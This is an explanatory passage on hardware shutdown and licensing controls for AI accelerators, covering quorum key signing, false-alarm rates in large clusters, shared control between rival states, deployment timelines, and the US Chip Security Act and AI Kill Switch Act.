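Two rival blocs can't outvote each other, so Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could secretly unlock chips, but either could shut them down by making its processor give wrong answers. The comparison circuit would sit inside nested enclosures, with each bloc supplying one. Aarne and Petrie suggest duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%, which they don't consider fatal.

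### Theft, loss and quorums

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the licence-signing key is in effect the governing authority. Anyone who steals the key can unlock every chip, and losing it can disable them all. Petrie would guard against loss by keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

Quorum signing can reduce both risks. Several parties each hold a key, and the chip accepts a licence only if enough of them sign it. The table assumes that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost each year, and that these events are independent.

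| Keys needed | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that nobody can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring all of several keys protects best against theft, but it makes loss more likely than using a single key does. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had this problem in its 2025 election. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, three trustees each held part of the key needed to count the votes. One of them lost his part, and the association had to void the result. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have worried much more about trustees colluding than about locking themselves out. The association could hold the election again with a new key, but owners of chips with the public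 key fixed in the silicon could not switch to a new one.

A designer could guard against this by building a second public key into every chip and keeping the matching private key in a vault. Petrie's batch keys would also limit the damage from any one loss, but with 100 keys, somebody is more likely to lose at least one.

Petrie's design would also require the quorum to sign extremely fast. A million chips would need 230,000 signatures a second, and a 3-of-5 rule would raise that to about 700,000. No official could review requests at that rate, so the keys would have to stay connected to computers that signed automatically. An attacker who took over enough of those computers could get licences without stealing a key. The hardware security modules that Petrie recommends make keys hard to copy, but they would still sign requests that seemed to come from an authorised computer.

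A firmware scheme with weekly licences would need fewer than two signatures a second for the same million chips. Officials could then approve lists of chips before anyone signed the licences. Petrie's authoriser could get closer to this by signing many nonces at once, but Petrie doesn't propose this, and each block would have more data to check.

A stolen key works equally well wherever the chip checks the licence, but the control's position affects whether the key can be replaced. An update could replace a key stored in firmware or a guarantee processor, while a chip with the key fixed in its circuits would accept the thief's licences for as long as it worked. However, a thief who stole the power to replace keys could install their own.

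Network failures are easier to prepare for. If owners keep a week's allowance and top it up daily, they have at least six days to restore contact with the authoriser. Power cuts are more dangerous because they erase the allowance in both of Petrie's designs, so a data centre couldn't restart its chips while the authoriser was unreachable. A guarantee processor with a battery-powered clock could avoid this, since a licence with an expiry date would still be valid when the power returned.

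### What a technician can repair

| Failure | Blocks on the die | Firmware on the die | Replaceable separate part | Sealed unit that destroys the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | New licence | Restart and new licence | Restart or new part | New accelerator |
| Bug in the licence check | New accelerator | Update from the maker | Update or new part | Update only |
| Broken control circuit | New accelerator | New accelerator | New part | New accelerator |
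| Authoriser outage | Chip stops when its allowance runs out | Chip stops when its allowance runs out | Chip stops when its licence expires | Chip stops when its licence expires |

The table assumes that the chip needs every block to work, and that nobody can open the sealed unit without triggering it.

A shutdown control is easiest to repair when it is a separate part that a technician can swap in minutes, but a smuggler can remove such a part just as quickly. Sealing it in an enclosure prevents this but also makes it hard for the operator to replace.

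Updates help honest owners more than they help the authoriser. Owners will quickly install a fix for a bug that wrongly stops their chips, but not for one that lets the chips run without permission. Rohlf expects these controls to be harder to patch than ordinary software because the adversary has the device.

Petrie and Aarne also consider a fallback that nobody can revoke, which would let a chip keep running at reduced speed after its permission expired. This would protect owners from an outage or a hostile authoriser. But if someone found a security flaw in the fallback, fixing the flaw would require the owner's cooperation.

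### False alarms in a cluster of 10,000 chips

A fault that is rare on one chip can be frequent in a cluster. Suppose that:

- a training job uses 10,000 accelerators and stops whenever one of them stops;
- each accelerator's control wrongly stops it once every 100 years on average;
- each stop costs the whole cluster half an hour.

The cluster would have 100 false alarms a year, or one every three or four days, and would lose 50 hours to them, about 0.6% of the year. At the rate of hardware interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of this size would have about 1,500 interruptions a year, so the control would make an existing problem slightly worse.

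If every false alarm destroyed an accelerator, the owner would lose 100 a year. The loss could still average about 100 if the owner sealed whole racks of 72 instead. At the same false-alarm rate per enclosure, the 139 racks would have one or two false alarms a year, and each would destroy 72 accelerators.

With Petrie's blocks, the cluster would have 100 million separate controls. If each one wrongly stopped its chip once a century, the training job would stop every 32 seconds. To keep false stops to 100 a year, each block would have to run for a million years between them.

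Ordinary circuits seem to be at least that reliable. If every hardware interruption in Meta's run had come from the transistors on the die, a group the size of one block would have failed about once every 13 million years. At that rate, all the blocks in the cluster would cause only seven or eight extra stops a year.

The fault-attack detectors that Petrie would add to the blocks are less predictable, because their false-alarm rate depends on how sensitive the designer makes them. If they were too sensitive, an ordinary dip in voltage might trigger them, which could erase the allowance in thousands of blocks at once. Petrie gives no false-alarm rate for them.

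Slowing a chip instead of stopping it would make some false alarms less disruptive. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles of throttling, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A chip used to answer users' questions could keep running slowly while someone investigated. Throttling helps much less in a training job whose chips have to wait for each other. In a job with 10,000 chips, one chip slowed to 1% of its speed, as in the RAND scheme that Ansari describes, could hold up the other 9,999 until the operator removed it.

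### Sharing control between rival states

A state that accepts a shutdown control has to worry that a rival could use it for sabotage or spying. Spying is the greater worry with a separate guarantee processor. The processor is easier to inspect than a block built into the chip, but it may be able to read everything in the accelerator's memory, including a model's weights. A block that only checks licences doesn't need that data. Petrie and Aarne would have the processor check the rules locally and produce a signed statement, which the owner could choose whether to share.

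Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to open. They wouldn't do this with the processor, because a hidden flaw in its licensing could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. They expect keeping the enclosure's designers away from the finished machines to prevent most misuse. That seems too optimistic for an enclosure that can destroy its contents, because a hidden timer could set it off even if no one had access to the machine.

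States could also share the power to issue licences. The number of signatures a chip needs then determines who can shut it down. With five states holding one key each, the choices are:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Five | Any state can license its own secret project |
| 3 of 5 | Three | Three states can act against the other two |
| 5 of 5 | One | Any state can shut down everyone's chips |

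Aarne and Petrie discuss both extremes. If one major state's signature were enough to keep the chips running, no government could use the switch against a rival that still had its own key. That would reassure states worried about sabotage, but the switch could stop only smugglers and others whom no participating state wanted to help. Requiring every participating state's signature would give each a veto. States that had fallen behind in AI could use it to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, so the leaders would have good reason to refuse such a rule.

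Under their preferred compromise, every approving state would have to sign a new set of rules, which would expire after, say, three months. If the states couldn't agree on a replacement, a smaller number of them could extend the current rules, so no single state could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

This gives states another way to cheat. A state could agree to stricter rules in public, then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but would also bring back the risk of a few states blocking everyone else. Aarne and Petrie's more ambitious remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to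 future research.

They are most worried about a state that finds a way round the control and keeps it secret. It could run its own chips freely while refusing to license anyone else's. They use a simple model of two rivals to show when such a state would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Breaking it first is worth

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning

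If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, winning is worth 1.5, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, then breaking the agreement is worth 1.35 times the state's chance of winning. The state would therefore keep the agreement unless it thought its chance of winning was above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. These values are only illustrative, but they show how a secret bypass could make an agreement unstable. A state with a bypass could use its chips while the other side's were still locked, which would raise its chance of winning, possibly above the threshold.

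For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips, provided it dealt with the original dangers. Each side would prove that it was following the rules but would still be able to use its chips to break them. If one side cheated, the other could respond as soon as it found out.

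## How soon the chips in use could be covered, and what the law asks for

Even if rival states agreed on who should hold the keys, they would have to wait for the hardware. How long they would wait depends heavily on whether the control is built into the chip or added as a separate part.

### How long each kind of control would take

A control built into the accelerator would take the longest to cover the chips in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with such a control would displace those without one in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts active work. Adding the control to all the leading designs would take the first one to four years, which they call a rough figure because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. New chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones useless for frontier work. They base that range on Epoch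 AI's data on the computing power supplied by each generation of Nvidia chips.

Ansari uses CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development and then four more years for the control to spread widely enough, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. If a chipmaker had started in December 2026, the two estimates would put the finish between the summer of 2030 and the end of 2034. No chipmaker is known to have started.

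Firmware licensing would be the quickest to introduce. Petrie thought it could be in use within a year, though among chips already sold it would mostly cover those whose owners cooperate.

Nobody seems to have published a timetable for a retrofit. Petrie and Aarne expect it to be faster than changing the die, but don't say by how many years. Their labour estimates for the enclosure and the guarantee processor add up to 14 to 54 person-years. A team of 20 could finish both in between eight months and 2.7 years if the work divided perfectly, but in practice it would take longer. IFP's proposed programme for related hardware would last three years. A plausible guess is therefore that a first product would be ready two or three years after someone pays for it.

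Technicians would then have to install it. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If one technician took four hours to seal a tray of four chips, sealing all of them would take about 20 million hours, or a year's work for 10,000 people. At $50 an hour, the labour would cost only $50 per chip. Getting the owners' consent would probably be much harder than finding the technicians.

| Control | Development | Spread to the chips that matter |
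|---|---|---|
| Built in (Petrie and Aarne) | 1–4 years | A further 2.7–3.9 years |
| Built in (CNAS) | 1.5–4 years | A further 4 years |
| Firmware (Petrie) | Up to 1 year | As fast as owners install it |
| Retrofit (guess from labour estimates) | 2–3 years | As fast as owners allow it |

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still run on the hardware in them. It now looks too late for any new hardware to be ready by 2027. A prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use, but it is far from being able to shut the accelerator down.

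Ansari sees a second deadline, because controls in the hardware are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari thinks this period could last about as long as the controls take to develop and spread, so a built-in control might be ready just as new chipmakers appear that don't have to use it.

### Old chips become a smaller share but keep working

Suppose the world's installed AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and every new chip has a switch from today. The old chips would supply 40% of the total after one year (1 ÷ 2.5), 16% after two years, and 6% after three.

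That growth rate fits recent data. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures are for sales, but after a few years of steady growth the installed total rises at nearly the same rate. On this simple model, the old chips' share falls to 8% after 2.7 years and 3% after 3.9 years, the two ends of Petrie and Aarne's range.

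Other assumptions give slower results:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Share of new computing power with the switch | Without the switch after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.5-fold | 90% | 46% | 24% | 16% |
| 1.5-fold | 100% | 67% | 44% | 30% |

The second row allows for chipmakers outside the scheme. Huawei, for example, designs its own accelerators in China, and American law can't make it include a switch. If such companies supplied a tenth of new computing power, the share without a switch would never fall below a tenth.

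Petrie and Aarne doubt that computing power can keep growing at today's rate after 2030, because data centres would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. If growth slows, as in the third row, chips with a built-in control that first shipped around 2030 might take much longer to replace the old ones than today's rate suggests.

The percentages also don't show how many chips would remain outside the scheme. After three years of fast growth, the 20.2 million existing chips would supply only 6% of computing power, but most of them would still work. A secret project with 10,000 chips, the size Petrie worries about, would need only one in every 2,000 of them. Ansari adds that algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a fixed number of old chips can train better models over time.

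Delay makes this worse, because the stock of chips without a switch keeps growing until the first chip with one ships. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a built-in control that first shipped after four years would leave about 16 times as much computing power outside the scheme as firmware that shipped on every new chip after one year. That is a strong reason to start with firmware even if a better control is being developed. But firmware doesn't help against an attacker who can easily defeat it, and an attacker who needs only 10,000 chips can choose the ones whose firmware is easiest to defeat.

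### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to becoming law deals with locating chips and does not cover shutting them down. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

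The text of the negotiated defence bill, Rogers' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days. On 9 December the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, and its wording may differ from the June amendment.

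In that amendment, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, defines a "chip security mechanism" very broadly. It can work through software, firmware or hardware, or it can be a physical security measure. The examples include:

- regular audits or stock checks where the chips are supposed to be;
- statements from a trusted company, such as an American cloud provider with continuous control of the chips, that all of them are accounted for;
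- location checks in which a chip exchanges messages with a server at a known place.

The location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the question, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip also has to prove its identity, or a smuggler could have another machine answer for it. Nvidia's recent chips already carry private keys that could be used for this.

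The Secretary of Commerce chooses which mechanisms to require and can vary them by region and company. Having an inspector count the chips could satisfy the act in one country, while chips in another might need new firmware.

### Deadlines that got longer

The June amendment sets these deadlines:

| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department does | Date if enacted at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
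| 210 days | Recommends mechanisms to Congress | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposes rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issues the final rule and starts requiring a mechanism on exports | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Reports on possible improvements | December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years after that study | May require the improvements | December 2030 |

Commerce would repeat the study of improvements every year for three more years. If it first identified an improvement in the last study, five years after enactment, that improvement might not become mandatory until the seventh year.

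Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the May 2025 version with the one the House committee passed in March. The deadline for the first mechanisms went from 180 days to a year, and the deadline for the first study of improvements went from one year to two. The May 2025 version also said that Commerce "shall" require suitable improvements, which the March version changed to "may". Rehman has no legal training and only assumes that industry pressure caused the changes, but the June amendment also loosened the bill. It says the final rule "may" make companies report chips whose location they can't confirm, where the March version said it must.

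Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic". A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. That seems right, and Commerce could require such inspections in its rules without waiting for Congress.

Commerce may also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this to be compulsory because a later treaty could use the record. Treaty inspectors who want to examine 300 random chips would need a list to draw them from.

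### Tracking a chip without being able to stop it

The Senate's original bill came closer to a shutdown control, but it only told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that this would in effect put a kill switch in American chips, and that lives could be at risk if attackers used it against hospitals or critical infrastructure.

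The June amendment drops that passage. Its study instead covers ways to prevent "tampering, disabling, or other manipulating" of chips, which is closer to protecting chips from a kill switch. The study also covers any other method Commerce thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A licence check would fit that description, so Commerce could probably study one.

The amendment says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places). This doesn't necessarily forbid the Secretary from requiring one, and the amendment leaves the Secretary's powers under older export law unchanged. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, therefore slightly overstates the clause when it concludes that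 the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A Secretary could try to argue that the older powers allow a kill switch requirement, though a court might well read the clause as a sign that Congress didn't want one.

Without a shutdown control, smuggled chips can keep working after they stop responding to the location checks. If the final rule includes the reporting duty, Commerce would at least learn that the chips were missing.

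The act would also miss many chips. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad seems to stay outside the rules until it is re-exported or transferred. The amendment doesn't apply to chips in the United States. If half of all new computing power stayed there and total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, 53% of the world's total would be outside the rules after three years, even if every newly exported chip complied.

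Commerce can also waive the requirements if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers can't deal with the volume of foreign chips that escape the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but they mean that the American requirement could weaken just as companies like Huawei supplied more of the market.

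Another bill in the package, the Match Act, could have the opposite effect. It would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and Techkoll reports that the defence bill presses allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese chip factories. If these measures slowed production of chips outside the scheme, hardware controls would have more time, which is Ansari's concern.

### What the industry says it can do

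The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In November Representative Foster said that Nvidia had reacted very differently in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of an interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

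Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone isn't strong evidence. But less than three weeks later Nvidia made its own tracking software compulsory for foreign cloud companies, which makes it hard to believe that tracking is infeasible. The association may have had other chipmakers in mind, or doubted that tracking would work against someone who tampers with the chip. Nvidia wouldn't say whether its software could prevent smuggling. In any case, the act accepts audits and company statements instead, and companies can already do both.

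The amendment would at least produce better evidence about tampering. Its study of improvements must estimate what it would cost to defeat each method on a large scale. The argument over editing finished chips lacks such figures. But Commerce could put the estimates in a classified annex, where they would add little to the public debate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Unlike the Chip Security Act, the AI Kill Switch Act provides for shutdown orders, but they would go to AI developers. The bill covers models that cost $100 million or more to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026) in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. It exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

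As its sponsors describe it, the bill doesn't require any particular chip. A developer could comply by using software to halt the model's jobs or by cutting power to the servers. A developer that rents its accelerators might need an agreement with the cloud company, but neither would need a licence check in the hardware.

Five days of maximum fines would equal the training cost of the cheapest model the bill covers. A full year of fines would come to $7.3 billion, which a company might pay rather than comply if it valued the model enough. A government that expected a company to refuse could send people to cut the power, if the data centre was on its territory. The bill therefore gives lawmakers little reason to add a shutdown control to chips in the United States, and it can't be enforced on smuggled chips or a foreign government's data centres, where such a control would be most useful.

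### Which designs the deadlines favour

Neither bill requires a shutdown control in the hardware, so neither decides between building it into the chip and adding a separate part. For tracking, the Chip Security Act favours firmware, software and inspections. It calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and it doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical hardware changes. Neither a new die nor a sealed guarantee processor, which nobody has finished designing, would be ready by the first deadline.

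The later stage gives chip designers more time. If Commerce required improvements at the end of 2030, designers would have had four years from enactment, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for adding a control to all the leading designs. A separate part could be ready sooner. But designers have little reason to start before they know what Commerce will require, and the first study isn't due until the end of 2028, so they might have only two years.

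The act puts the duty on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, and exempts companies that only manufacture them. This suits firmware and built-in controls, since both need the designer's help anyway. A third party that wanted to sell a retrofit would have to persuade Commerce to accept it as an approved mechanism. The definition is broad enough to allow that, provided the part can show where the chip is.

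Foster intends to introduce his licensing bill in the new year. Newsroom America reports that a chip would have to pass the licence check before it could connect. If Congress gave that bill a one-year deadline as well, firmware would probably be the only design that could meet it. Part of the system would already exist because of the location checks, since a chip that can prove its identity to a trusted server could use the same connection to request a licence.
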